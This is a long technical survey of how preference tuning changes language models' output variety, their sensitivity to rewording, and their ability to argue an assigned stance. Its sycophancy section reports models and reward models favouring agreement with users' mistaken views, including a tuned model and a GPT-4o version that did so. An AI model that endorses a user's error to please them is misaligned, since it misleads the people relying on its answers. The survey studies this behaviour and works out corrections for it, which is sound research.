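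For stories, a language model rates the quality of each story in a pair and the difference between them, and the score is the product of these three numbers. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score more than triples, so it could still rise if the difference between stories fell by two thirds. The finding is good evidence that tuned models can be more useful when someone wants several acceptable answers, but not that their within-prompt entropy rose.

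Karouzos and colleagues separate the two effects by measuring variety among all answers and then among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another, where most of the lost variety had come from incorrect answers.

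The remaining variety matters when a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. An RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems in one attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

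### Entropy can rise before it falls

The stage-wise figures compare models at the end of each stage, but entropy can change direction within a stage. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens during preference tuning of two of Cohere's Command R models. Under DPO, this entropy first rose and then fell.

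DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers even while both lose probability. Shi and colleagues reason that tokens from preferred answers start with most of the probability, so lowering their share at first spreads probability more evenly. Once these tokens fall below their competitors, the distribution narrows around other tokens. For example, if a token with a single competitor falls from 80% probability to 50% and then to 20%, the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 and then returns to 0.72.

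The entropy often began to fall at about the point where the model's answers started to do worse in comparisons with those of other models. With a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough, entropy among the top ten tokens kept rising instead. Those ten tokens also lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, which made the output more random.

More recent work explains how the later narrowing can happen. When an update lowers the score of a rejected token, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities of two other tokens and $\eta$ is the step size, then for an update to the scores themselves,

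$$\Delta\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\eta\,(p_i-p_j).$$

Under DPO, if two tokens are both absent from the training pair, the likelier one gains probability relative to the other. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured this "squeezing" in Pythia-410M, a small model. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4, but raised that of the model's top choices by 5.9.

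They then weakened the push against rejected answers that were already very unlikely. With this change, preferred answers gained about 1.2 in log-probability, and unrelated answers lost between 1.4 and 3.9 on average, down from 27.6. The gap between preferred and rejected answers still grew, though by about 40% less. This suggests that much of the narrowing was a side effect of how DPO widened that gap.

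Two other studies support parts of this account. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability of preferred answers rises slowly under DPO and then declines. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A falling probability can raise or lower entropy, as the 80% example shows, so neither result replicates the entropy curve, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the 2024 experiments.

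### A topic settled before the first word

A tuned model's semantic entropy can be low before it has written anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. On every prompt, the tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model chose its own, and it named fewer topics in total. G. and Lindsey interpret this as evidence that the tuned model commits to a topic before the first word. The counts alone cannot establish that, since a model could also produce them by choosing its topic at the first word from a very uneven distribution.

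In a second experiment, G. and Lindsey tested what happens when the reply begins with another topic. They took a short opening, such as "Haggis is", from the model's own reply to a prompt about haggis, placed it after either that prompt or the open prompt about food, and let the model continue. In all eight domains, the tuned model's continuations had higher average token entropy after the open prompt than after the specific one. The base model showed the reverse. A likely reason is that the opening narrows a choice the base model had left open, but conflicts with the topic the tuned model would have chosen.

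The supplied opening is part of the condition, so this is a response to the input in the broad sense. It is not evidence of greater input sensitivity, because entropy measures how wide a distribution is, not how far it has moved. Both models also responded to the change of prompt, but in opposite directions.

Narrowing can make a supplied topic more surprising. The surprise of a word with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. If a base model chooses evenly among 20 foods, each has a surprise of 4.3 bits. If a tuned model chooses pizza 95% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other 19 foods, each of those 19 has a surprise of 8.6 bits.

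To see how surprise affects later entropy, G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to a text. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ its surprise, their fitted relation is equivalent to

$$H'-H\approx a\,(S-H)+\beta H.$$

The coefficient $a$, which gives the effect of unexpected surprise, was similar in the base and tuned models, but $\beta$ differed. It was strongly negative for the tuned model in a chat and close to zero for both models on ordinary web text. Tuning therefore seems to have made entropy fall steadily during the model's own replies, rather than strengthening the reaction to each unexpected token.

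Other evidence also suggests that the model's own text is the important factor. Each of five large tuned models had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four. The base version of Llama showed almost no such difference. In Olmo 3 32B, the difference first appeared after SFT, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it appeared in other positions too.

Yang and colleagues tested how models react to unexpected information from outside the reply. They described a task and a partial plan, such as a robot's route through a warehouse, then added a message. The branching factor rose more when the message reported a blocked corridor or contained random characters than when it reported normal progress. The rise was smallest in the most heavily tuned models, and sometimes close to zero. If tuning made models react more to unexpected input in general, the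 rise should have been largest in those models. However, this comparison uses absolute changes, which may look small in a model whose branching factor starts near 1.

These experiments are better explained by sensitivity to departures from what the model would have written than by general sensitivity to the prompt. They do not isolate the role of a plan. G. and Lindsey came closest to doing so. They asked the tuned model whether someone else had supplied the opening of its reply, and replaced its stored internal representation of the open prompt with that of the matching specific prompt, leaving the reply unchanged. Before the replacement, the probability of answering yes was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

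This suggests that the model compares the reply with a topic stored while it read the prompt. But the explicit answer did not depend on the internal surprise signal that affects entropy, so the experiment does not explain why entropy rises. A more direct test would place the tuned model's favourite topic after the open prompt. If "Pizza is" left entropy low and "Haggis is" raised it, the rise would be due to the unexpected topic rather than to having a supplied opening. Neither result would show how the model reacts when a user rewords the question; that requires the paraphrase tests in the next section.

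## Paraphrases and user opinions, which should not change the answer

The correct answer to a factual question doesn't depend on how the question is worded or what the user thinks the answer is. If a language model's answers change with either, the model has an unwanted sensitivity. The evidence that preference tuning increases this sensitivity is weak for paraphrases and stronger for user opinions.

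### A larger share of the variation comes from wording

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Meta made the chat version with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. The study took the first 1,000 questions from the validation sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions (whose questions come from web searches) and reworded each one. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" could become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"

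They drew twelve answers to each question, divided equally among two, three, four or six wordings. They then turned each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. The total variance of the vectors splits into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}}=U_{\text{within}}+U_{\text{between}}.$$

$U_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance among answers to the same wording, and $U_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average answers to different wordings. Cox and colleagues measure sensitivity as the ratio $U_{\text{between}}/U_{\text{total}}$.

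This ratio is above zero even for a model that ignores wording, because averages of a few random answers differ by chance. With $n$ answers per wording, its expected value is about $1/n$. The table gives the ratio as a percentage:

| Wordings × answers | Expected if wording has no effect | Natural Questions, base → chat | TriviaQA, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7 | 25.5 → 32.1 | 34.0 → 38.0 |
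| 3 × 4 | 25.0 | 32.0 → 36.5 | 38.0 → 40.7 |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3 | 40.3 → 43.9 | 44.2 → 46.3 |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0 | 53.4 → 54.6 | 52.8 → 53.5 |

The chat version had the higher ratio in all eight comparisons. Cox and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to wording and suggest that tuning may have made it overfit to particular phrasings.

### How repetition alone can raise the ratio

The share of total variance that lies between wordings also rises when answers to the same wording vary less. If the variance between wordings is 1 and the variance within them is 3, the share is 25%. Halving the variance within wordings raises it to 40%, although the average answers to different wordings are as far apart as before.

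A fall of about 48% in the variance within wordings would be enough to explain the Natural Questions result. After allowing for sampling noise, it would raise the ratio from 25.5% to 32.1% even if the effect of wording stayed the same. Tuned models often lose that much variety. Cox and colleagues report only the ratio for the Llama models, not the two variances, so readers cannot tell from their figures which part changed.

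Whether this counts as greater input sensitivity depends on the measure. Two normal distributions whose means are one unit apart have a total variation distance of 0.20 if each has a variance of 4, and 0.28 if each has a variance of 2. The lower variance makes the answers to the two wordings easier to tell apart, even though the difference between their averages is the same. Anyone who claims that the chat model reacts more to wording needs to specify the measure.

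The formula also gives a misleading score when all twelve answers to a question agree across both wordings. To avoid dividing by zero in this case, Cox and colleagues add a small number $\epsilon$ to the numerator and $2\epsilon$ to the denominator. The ratio is then $\epsilon/2\epsilon$, or 50%, which is three times the 16.7% expected of a model that ignores wording.

The definition suggests the reported figures are averages over questions. If so, a model that repeats itself on more questions will look more sensitive. Suppose wording affects neither version, but the chat version gives twelve matching answers on an extra 20% of Natural Questions. Its ratio would then exceed the base model's by about 6.7, 5.0, 3.3 and 0 percentage points in the four rows of the table, compared with actual differences of 6.6, 4.5, 3.6 and 1.2. On TriviaQA, an extra 12% would give differences of 4.0, 3.0, 2.0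 and 0, compared with actual differences of 4.0, 2.7, 2.1 and 0.7.

A real increase in sensitivity large enough to explain the first row should shrink more slowly, to about 4 points on Natural Questions and 2.4 on TriviaQA in the last row. The pattern therefore fits repetition better, but it isn't proof, because Cox and colleagues do not report how often all the answers agreed. Both versions are above 50% in the last row, where a repeated answer scores the same as the no-effect baseline. So both seem to react to wording, and the chat version may react slightly more.

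They also tested, without using the ratio, how well the variance among twelve answers predicts whether the model is wrong, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Spreading the answers over six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's score from 79.2 to 83.6 on TriviaQA and from 68.1 to 73.1 on Natural Questions. The base model's scores rose by less than one point. Rewording a question evidently reveals uncertainty that doesn't show when the chat model answers the same wording repeatedly. But this too could happen even if the chat model is no more sensitive to wording than the base model. If its twelve answers to one wording are nearly identical, they carry little information about its uncertainty, and rewording can add some without any increase in sensitivity.

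### Paraphrases and formats on another measure

A second measure avoids the denominator. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take $N$ wordings $c_1,\dots,c_N$ of one request and the model's response $y_j$ to each. They then calculate how much the probability of each response changes when another wording replaces its own:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i,j}\frac{1}{L_j}\left|\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid c_i)}{\pi(y_j\mid c_j)}\right|.$$

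Dividing by $L_j$, the number of tokens in the response, makes long and short responses comparable. A score of zero means rewording has no effect on these probabilities.

Researchers compared the base and tuned versions of four models on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. GPT-3.5 wrote twenty paraphrases of each prompt. A separate test changed only the format, such as the layout and labels around the question.

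| Model, base → tuned | Multiple choice, paraphrased | Multiple choice, reformatted | Open-ended, paraphrased | Open-ended, reformatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.160 → 0.135 | 1.12 → 0.81 | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.202 → 0.164 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.110 → 0.134 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.150 → 0.150 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.108 → 0.126 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.217 → 0.124 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.189 → 0.831 | 1.67 → 1.50 | 0.281 → 0.633 | 0.369 → 0.192 |

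All four tuned models were more sensitive to paraphrases of open-ended requests, but most were less sensitive to changes of format. Tuning can therefore increase sensitivity to one kind of change that should not matter while reducing sensitivity to another.

The base models' scores on multiple choice may partly reflect confusion about how to answer. When the prompt included one worked example, the paraphrase score fell from 0.160 to 0.035 for the base Llama 2, but only from 0.135 to 0.064 for the chat version. The chat version went from slightly less sensitive than the base to almost twice as sensitive. With one example, the tuned Mistral model was also almost twice as sensitive as its base version.

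POSIX also has difficulty with narrow distributions, because its score can rise when a model becomes more confident in general, without any new response to the wording. In the earlier example of sharpening, the probability of one of two answers is 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. If the model gives the more likely answer each time, sharpening raises the POSIX score from 0.20 to 1.00. If the probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.8, sharpening lowers the score from 0.12 to 0.001.

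To separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning, Chatterjee and colleagues trained two of the base models only on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions. On paraphrased open-ended requests, Llama 2 scored 0.252 before this training and 0.267 after it, far below the chat version's 0.660. The rest of the gap could come from RLHF or from the conversational demonstrations that Meta used for its own supervised tuning. Mistral's scores rose much less, from 0.242 for the base model to 0.296 for the fully tuned version. FLAN alone raised the score to 0.278, two thirds of that increase.

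### Before and after supervised tuning

The same group later studied the question with more control over the training. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) tuned five base models on each of three datasets. The usual method, which computes the training loss only on the response and not the prompt, often left models more sensitive to rewording than they were before tuning. Llama 3 8B became more sensitive on all three datasets.

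The usual method gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the study tried 35 ways of weighting the prompt and the response, and one picked at random would give the lowest sensitivity in fewer than one of the fifteen combinations on average. The comparison with the base models is more informative, as is the finding that giving the response less weight consistently reduced sensitivity.

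The group then applied DPO to all 525 tuned models, but reported POSIX only for the models before DPO. Measuring it again afterwards would have isolated the effect of preference tuning on sensitivity to paraphrases.

Supervised tuning on a single task can have the opposite effect. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each training run used one fixed instruction, and the test used ten other wordings of it. Choi measured sensitivity as the standard deviation, across the ten wordings, of a score for how well the model ranks search results.

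| Model | Before tuning | After tuning, short instruction | After tuning, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Sensitivity fell by 54 to 71% in the two smaller models, even though each had trained on only one wording. In the largest model, neither training instruction produced a statistically significant change, but the difference between their effects was significant. All three models were already instruction-tuned before Choi's training, so the results apply to further specialisation rather than to turning a base model into an assistant.

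The measured effect of tuning also depended on how Choi read the model's answer. On a second task, the 8B model judged whether products matched a search. When Choi used the answers the model wrote, sensitivity rose after tuning from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels instead, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time, so formatting errors do not explain the difference between the two methods.

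Choi's measure can miss wording effects that cancel out. If one wording helps with half the questions and hurts with the other half, the average score may not change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that such effects are common. Across four models, the interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example.

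### Training on many wordings

If training on one wording leaves a model sensitive to others, a natural remedy is to train on several. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on four base models. They trained the models on 48 datasets, each with a set of prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets from task types left out of training.

The simplest approach uses several templates during training but only one in each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. It usually worked as well as any other. With this approach, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.363 with its worst template, up from 0.210 when trained on one template per dataset. Putting every template for an example into the same batch also narrowed the gap between templates, but mostly by lowering the best scores.

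Two more elaborate methods target sensitivity directly. PPCL adds a penalty when different templates lead to different output probabilities, and CoIN trains the model to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts. Both changed what they were designed to change during training, but the effect did not carry over well. PPCL gave Llama 3.2 1B more consistent probabilities than any other method on new examples from the training tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the model was the least consistent of all those trained on several templates.

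Under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained as high as 40 to 57% of performance. One obstacle is that, for 57 to 64% of the weights, at least two templates pushed the weight in opposite directions. In later work, Sadrieh removed the conflicting parts of these updates. This nearly halved the variance on individual examples in models where training adjusted every weight, with little loss of accuracy.

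None of this training involved preferences, but it shows that a model has to learn low sensitivity to wording across many tasks, and that it can learn this on familiar tasks without it carrying over to new ones. A reward model has the same problem, and tuning with a small $\beta$ magnifies any inconsistency between its scores under two paraphrases of a prompt.

### When the user states an opinion

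Sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong, involves a systematic change in reward. A typical test adds the user's guess to a factual question. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can, which is incorrect. A hesitant guess may be weak evidence when the model is unsure, but it should not change an answer the model would otherwise get right.

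Earlier work had already linked sycophancy to preference tuning. In 2022, Perez and colleagues were among the first to measure sycophancy, and they found that it tended to increase with model size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites later work showing that several commercial assistants were sycophantic and that people were more likely to prefer responses matching a user's views. In 2025, OpenAI attributed a sycophantic version of GPT-4o to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. These observations suggested that human ratings were responsible, but did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

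Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when the reward alone is enough. Let $A(c,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's view and 0 if it corrects it. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}/Z(c)$. The share of agreeing answers therefore changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(c)}.$$

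(Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty's weight.) Tuning makes agreement more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is larger for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. It multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are these two averages.

When the penalty is strong, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, but when it is weak, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time before tuning, and every agreeing answer earns 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Agreement then rises to 55% at $\beta=2$ but falls to 15% at $\beta=0.5$, because tuning at the lower value shifts most of the probability to the few corrections that earn 3.

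Shapira and colleagues add that a reference model confident in the truth is nearly immune, because it almost never agrees with the error before optimisation. This holds only while the penalty is strong, since a small $\beta$ can make even a rare answer common.

### From raters' preferences to an irrelevant cue

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the usual reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap between the mean rewards.

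Even if raters usually prefer agreement, the reward gap may not be positive. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the mean reward is higher for correction.

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because they seem kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they do not test this. Adding raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that when shared working conditions bias raters in the same direction, checking whether they agree with one another does not remove the bias. The same would be true if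 raters shared a preference for answers that agree with the user.

Unlike a political or factual slant, this bias changes direction with the user's opinion. Raters can favour whichever answer the user already believes, so a dataset that covers both sides equally does not cancel it. In the earlier split of the reward, the bias belongs to the prompt-dependent part, because the reward varies with a detail of the prompt that should not matter.

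A small example shows how much depends on the size of the bonus for agreeing with the user. Suppose the question about muscle and fat can only be answered "yes" or "no", and the reference model wrongly answers "yes" 50% of the time when the user thinks yes and 30% of the time when the user thinks no. The reward adds one bonus for a true answer and another for agreement, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Model | "Yes" if the user thinks yes | "Yes" if the user thinks no | Within-prompt entropy, bits |
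|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 0.94 |
| Truth bonus 0.3, agreement bonus 0.1 | 12% | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| Truth bonus 0.1, agreement bonus 0.3 | 88% | 0.8% | 0.30 |

Changing the user's opinion changes the reward gap by twice the agreement bonus, whatever the truth bonus is. By the log-odds identity, the opinion's effect on the log-odds therefore grows in both tuned models, from 0.85 to 2.85 with the larger truth bonus and to 6.85 with the larger agreement bonus. But a user would notice the difference in probability between the two prompts, which shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11 with the larger truth bonus and grows to 87 with the larger agreement bonus. Both tuned models have the same within-prompt entropy, so the loss of variety doesn't show whether the user's opinion has come to matter more or less.

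### Rewards that favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from an existing test of sycophancy. Some prompts suggested an answer, while others asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers.

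On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar across the three reward models, which had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher when the user challenged the model.

These percentages are approximate for reasons beyond sampling. Telling a model to be supportive changes both its tone and its conclusion, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have partly rewarded the tone. Some of their prompts also contain no error, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

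They next checked whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. A Llama 3 model with only supervised tuning answered each prompt several times, and a reward model chose the best answer. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Part of this result follows from the design if the same reward model measures the gap and picks the answers. But the answers used to measure the gap came from a different model, so the gap carries over to new answers.

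The most direct evidence about preference tuning comes from comparing that supervised model with a version tuned further by RLHF, using PPO. The PPO version agreed with users' errors more often. Both models learned from the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations cannot explain the difference, although they might for Llama 2 Chat. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and only prompts that contain an opinion. Tuning may simply have made the PPO version less accurate, so showing that the opinion had more influence would require both models' answers to the same questions without it.

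### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. On prompts where the user is wrong, it subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. When agreement would otherwise rise, the penalty is

$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0},$$

which returns the share of agreeing answers to its level in the reference model. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model. They do not test it in training, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and training against an imperfect detector could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

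The correction limits sycophancy, but the answer still depends on the user's opinion. In the example with the larger agreement bonus, a penalty of 0.2 brings the share of wrong answers back from 88% to 50% when the user thinks yes. When the user thinks no, the user is right, so no penalty applies and the share stays at 0.8%. The user's opinion now changes the share of wrong answers by 49 percentage points, compared with 20 before tuning. Penalising agreement with correct opinions as well would reduce that difference, but it would also reduce the reward for correct answers. Removing the agreement bonus from the reward would avoid that loss, because correct answers would keep the bonus for the truth whichever opinion the user holds.

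## Instructions to take another perspective

A model should give the same answer to a factual question whatever the user's opinion, but it should change its text when told to argue for a particular view. If it defends small government when asked to make the case for a larger one, it is not sensitive enough to the prompt. Two studies have seemingly conflicting results on how tuning affects the ability to argue for an assigned view. In a 2024 study, preference-tuned models adopted a stated view more reliably than models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In a 2026 study, tuning models toward one side of a disagreement made them much worse at taking the other side when told to.

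### Personas that are easier to adopt but more alike

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) uses 60 stances on politics, race and gender from American surveys, in opposing pairs such as preferring a larger or a smaller government. A persona was either a stance alone or a stance plus a demographic such as "political liberal". For each persona, a model was asked to write 50 statements that such a person would agree with and others would not. GPT-4 then judged which of the two opposing stances each statement supported, and its labels closely matched human ones on a sample of 1,200. *Steerability* is the share of statements that supported the requested stance.

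Six of the seven models they tested descend from Llama 2. Tülu 2 has an SFT version and a DPO version, and Llama 2 Chat is Meta's RLHF version. Each comes in two sizes, which the table averages:

| | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, stance alone | 81.1% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Steerability, with a demographic that often holds the stance | 82.0% | 87.4% | 89.6% |
| Steerability, with a demographic that seldom holds it | 71.3% | 76.9% | 79.6% |
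| Average distance between statements for one persona | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The judge always chose one of two opposing stances, so the first row also measures wanted sensitivity. If the average steerability is $s$, requesting the opposite stance changes the share of statements that support the original one by $2s-1$ on average. That is 62 percentage points for SFT, 76 for DPO and 81 for RLHF. The tuned models took the requested stance more often but gave a narrower range of reasons for it. The range did not narrow just because they failed less often, since the distances in the last row include only statements that supported the requested stance.

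Steerability was about ten points lower in every column when the prompt paired a stance with a demographic that seldom holds it than with one that often does. The models sometimes wrote the view they associated with the group, even though the prompt specified the opposite. Preference tuning made the models respond more strongly to the stated stance but did not much reduce the influence of the misleading label.

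Liu and colleagues caution that Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 were trained on different data, so the last column may reflect Meta's data as much as its use of RLHF. The comparison within Tülu 2 avoids this problem and shows a smaller gain in steerability and a smaller loss of variety.

The gains were larger for stances associated with liberals and women, and a few stances became harder to elicit even though average compliance rose. When asked to express the view that women who run for office are not held to higher standards than men, the SFT models complied 58% of the time and the RLHF models 50%.

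A model's own answer to a survey question was a poor predictor of which side it could argue. The models were easier to steer toward the stance they had chosen in a multiple-choice version only 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A model's default behaviour is therefore a separate question from what it can do when instructed, and the 2026 study measures both.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

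In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per method, and tested each copy on questions left out of training.

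*Default collapse* occurs when the model nearly always takes the trained side on prompts that name no perspective. To measure steerability, they instructed the model to follow first one side and then the other. A question counts as steerable only if the model obeys both times, so a model that ignores the instruction scores zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 before and after SFT, and after a later repair:

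| | Before | After SFT toward one side | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after only 48 training updates. The final results were almost the same on questions about work and family, which training did not cover.

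Preference tuning had similar effects, but steerability depended strongly on the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$. (Dierking and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, so the values here are converted.) After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely onto one side at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta=2$ and fell below 25% at $\beta=0.05$. A model can therefore have a one-sided default and still take the other side when instructed.

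With RLHF on Llama 3.1, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at $\beta=0.2$ to 92% at $\beta=0.001$, and steerability declined faster when the penalty was weaker. These figures are less reliable than those for SFT because the test compares the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, and after RLHF the models assigned the two letters less than half of the total probability on average.

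Disagreement among raters did little to stop one side from dominating the answers unless the raters were almost evenly split. When Dierking and colleagues reversed a quarter of the preference labels, the model still took the trained side in 93% of default answers at $\beta=0.001$. With 45% reversed, it did so in 70%. This resembles the majority vote that theory predicts for small $\beta$.

The models were trained only on multiple-choice questions, but the effects partly carried over to free text. A judge model rated how strongly written answers supported a given side, from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support. After SFT, support for the trained side in default answers rose from 4.0 to 6.1. When the instruction called for the other side, support for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, which is still above neutral on average.

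In free text, RLHF models' average score for following the two instructions fell from 6.3 to 4.3 at $\beta=0.1$, but only to 5.4 with the weaker penalty of $\beta=0.001$. Weakening the penalty therefore did not make the models harder to steer. Training length mattered more than the strength of the penalty.

No training prompt contained an instruction to take a side, so training on neutral prompts must have caused the loss of steerability by changing weights that the network also uses to respond to such instructions.

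The simplest form this could take is a uniform shift, like the one a constant reward gap produces. Suppose that before training, the log-odds of the trained side are 3 when the instruction names that side and −3 when it names the other, giving the trained side shares of 95% and 5%. Adding 5 to the log-odds under every prompt raises these shares to 99.97% and 88%, so the trained side is more likely under both instructions. This matches the steering failures on multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the trained side whichever one the instruction named.

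### Whether the model can't or won't

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it cannot identify which answer fits the requested view, or because it can but does not comply. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. To separate the two, they gave the model a description of one side and asked which of the two answers matched it, regardless of the model's own preference. They counted a question as recognised if the model chose the correct answer for both sides.

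Recognition and steerability usually declined together. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, and only a smaller group looked like "won't" failures.

However, the recognition test may overstate how much the models had forgotten. A model that has learned to choose the trained side whenever it sees these two options will fail the test even if it understands the description. The free-text results suggest that this happened to some extent. After 1,314 updates, Llama 3.1 followed both multiple-choice instructions on only 0.7% of questions, but its free-text answers still leaned toward the side it had been trained against when it was told to take that side.

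A second dataset, made up of survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree, also weakens the link between recognition and steerability. Before training, Llama 3.1 recognised both groups' answers on only 13% of these questions but followed both instructions on 46%, so it could be steered on some questions where it failed the recognition test. SFT toward one group then raised recognition to 33% but lowered steerability to 31%.

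The repair in the table above was further training on the recognition task alone. It brought steerability on the cultural-value questions back to 95%, and the trained side remained the default in most runs. Free-text steering recovered to slightly above its original level, although 13% of the answers were no longer usable. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. Still, the ability was quick to restore, and restoring it did not require undoing the default.

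### Pairs that reward following the prompt

The two studies are easier to reconcile if one looks at what each training signal rewards. Suppose prompt $c$ calls for answer A and prompt $c'$ calls for answer B, and the training data contain a preference pair for each. Let $g(c)$ be $\beta$ times the amount by which tuning has raised the log-odds of A over B under $c$. The DPO loss on the two pairs is

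$$-\log\sigma\big(g(c)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-g(c')\big).$$

At the start of tuning, both gaps are zero and the loss is $2\log 2$. A uniform shift toward either answer keeps the two gaps equal and can only increase the loss. The loss falls below its starting value only if $g(c)>g(c')$, meaning the change of prompt has a larger effect on the log-odds than it had in the reference model. If A is instead the preferred answer in every pair, the model can reduce the loss by shifting uniformly toward A, without using the prompt.

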